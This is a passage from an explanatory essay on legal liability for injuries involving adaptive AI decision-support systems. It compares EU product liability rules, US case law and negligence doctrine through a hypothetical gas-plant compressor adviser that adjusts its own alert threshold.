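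This would have filled part of the gap for deployers, since the product liability directive's disclosure rules do not cover ordinary negligence claims. But it would have been of limited use for decision support, because one of its recitals excluded harm from a human decision when the AI system had only provided information or advice that the person took into account. That exclusion might or might not have covered a claim about a missing alert. Even if the claim had qualified, the worker would have had to prove that an alert would have prevented the injury.

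Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal.

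### The United States

The United States has no general liability statute for AI, so most claims depend on state law. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products in most states, but for design defects many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This makes the test similar to the one for negligence. At the gas plant, a 25 per cent cap would be an obvious alternative design.

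American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review that reasoning.

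*Lowe v. Cerner* (2022) concerned hospital ordering software, which is closer to decision support. A patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and the family argued that the software had led staff to monitor the patient's oxygen less closely than the surgeon intended. A federal appeals court revived the claim against the software company. The court did not have to decide who is liable when software changes its own settings, and that question appears to remain open in American courts.

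Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The manufacturer of Matthias's learning lift could not use that defence in California, though defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault.

Injured employees usually receive workers' compensation regardless of fault and in return cannot sue their employer for negligence. The exceptions are narrow, so a worker who wants full damages will often sue the AI system's provider.

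### Whether the overseer could oversee

Negligence law compares a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Andrew Selbst, an American legal scholar, argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that AI strains this approach, partly because users may be unable to predict a system's errors and have limited ability to respond to them. If no reasonable supervisor could have noticed that the system had changed a threshold, the supervisor was not negligent, and the injured person may have no claim.

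One solution is for courts to ask whether the supervisor had the information, time and authority to oversee the system. If not, the court would consider whether the organisation that assigned the job is liable. In the earlier example of a seal failure, the supervisor had too little time to prevent the harm and did nothing wrong, but the plant was probably at fault if it relied on that person instead of installing an automatic trip.

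This approach uses ordinary negligence principles, since courts already consider the circumstances in which people act, and organisations can be negligent in how they arrange work. If courts treated a deployer's failure to give its overseers the capacity to oversee the system as a breach, that would answer the main objection, which is that deployers might benefit from keeping overseers ignorant. It is harder to decide how much capacity is enough, because requiring perfect understanding would rule out most useful software. Evidence from drills and test cases would give judges a more practical standard.

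### Three versions of the plant case

Suppose the adviser entered service in 2028 in a member state with the new product liability rules, and its provider can update it remotely. One of the compressors fails when *p* is 0.03 and injures a maintenance technician.

In the first version, the provider's design put no cap on the threshold, so 14 rejections had raised it to 0.0396 and there was no alert. The technician has a strong claim that the adviser was defective, because it was supposed to warn of failures and adjusted itself on poor evidence. The plant's managers accepted the rule, but that doesn't reduce what the provider owes the technician, since another party's fault does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The provider may be able to recover part of the cost from the plant.

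Causation would be the hardest part of the claim. In the earlier reconstruction, an alert had a 54 or a 45 per cent chance of preventing the failure, depending on how often supervisors acted on alerts. This difference could decide a negligence claim under English or American law, where the claimant must normally show that an alert would more likely than not have prevented the failure. Many continental courts require greater certainty, so even 54 per cent might not be enough. Under the directive, the court could presume causation once the technician has proved the defect, and the provider would then have to rebut that presumption.

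In the second version, the provider delivered the adviser with a 25 per cent cap, and the plant removed the cap. The cap would have held the threshold at 0.0243 and preserved the alert. If the plant's engineers bypassed the cap against the provider's instructions, the plant may have become the manufacturer and may therefore be strictly liable. If they used a switch on the provider's own settings page, the technician can argue that the provider authorised the change and is still liable.

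New York's highest court has decided similar cases about physical guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the resulting injury. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder without its guard, the court held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn users against removing a safety device. By analogy, a provider that makes a cap removable should clearly explain the danger of removing it.

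Even if the plant has become the manufacturer, it may invoke the immunity that protects employers from lawsuits by their employees. Article 15 prevents national law from excluding a manufacturer's liability, but a recital leaves social security and insurance schemes outside the directive. Courts will have to decide whether an employer that is also the manufacturer keeps its immunity.

In the third version, the threshold is still 0.02. The adviser clearly warns of a worn bearing, but the supervisor keeps the compressor running to meet a production target. The technician would struggle to prove a defect, because the adviser gave the warning. Causation is easier to prove than in the first version, since a shutdown would have prevented this kind of failure nine times in ten.

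The supervisor was probably negligent, and the plant would normally be liable for an employee's negligence at work, except in legal systems that give employers immunity. The plant itself may also be negligent if it penalised supervisors for stopping machines. If the supervisor had been injured instead, any claim against the provider would be even weaker, because the directive allows courts to reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault.

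A company that designed a system can be liable even when a user ignored its warning. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault for a fatal crash to a Tesla driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. The driver had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a dropped phone. The technician would need comparable evidence about the adviser's design, for example that it buried serious alerts among so many needless ones that supervisors predictably stopped reading them.

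### For and against strict liability for adaptive systems

Supporters of strict liability argue that an injured person cannot reasonably be expected to find the careless decision in a system that keeps changing. The provider knows how the system learns, can test it on data from many sites, and can insure against losses. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament whom Stanciuc quotes, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer nobody would excuse on the grounds of innovation.

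Strict liability also affects how much dangerous activity takes place. Suppose the plant makes 1,000 decisions to keep compressors running when *p* is 0.015. Each decision is reasonable given the plant's costs, so the plant would owe nothing under a negligence rule for the roughly 15 failures that follow. Under strict liability for the full loss, it would pay about 15 × 49 = 735 units. Running would still be cheaper than stopping each time, but the plant would have a reason to buy better sensors or operate fewer old compressors.

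The product liability directive requires a defect and mainly targets manufacturers. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed going further, with strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, including those who use them, and compensation capped at 2 million euros for death or personal injury. Under this rule, an injured person would not need to determine whether the software or the plant's procedures had failed.

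Opponents of such liability rules say they raise costs and discourage useful products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, wants less regulation and considers the AI Act sufficient. The Act addresses only part of the problem, however, because it tries to prevent harm but does not compensate injured people. A stronger objection is that providers have limited control over how a deployer uses an advisory system. If the provider pays for accidents caused mainly by production pressure, the deployer has less reason to be careful, unless the provider can recover the money from the deployer.

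Strict liability could also lead providers to lock their systems to avoid liability for automatic changes, and a locked system would become less accurate as machines wear. The directive partly counters this by holding manufacturers responsible when they fail to supply necessary safety updates. At the gas plant, where wear is slow, tested releases would have few drawbacks and would make failures easier to investigate. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest against a provider that chose automatic learning where tested releases would have worked. For deployers, fault-based liability with better access to evidence is easier to defend, because what a plant should have done depends on what its provider told it and what its staff could see.
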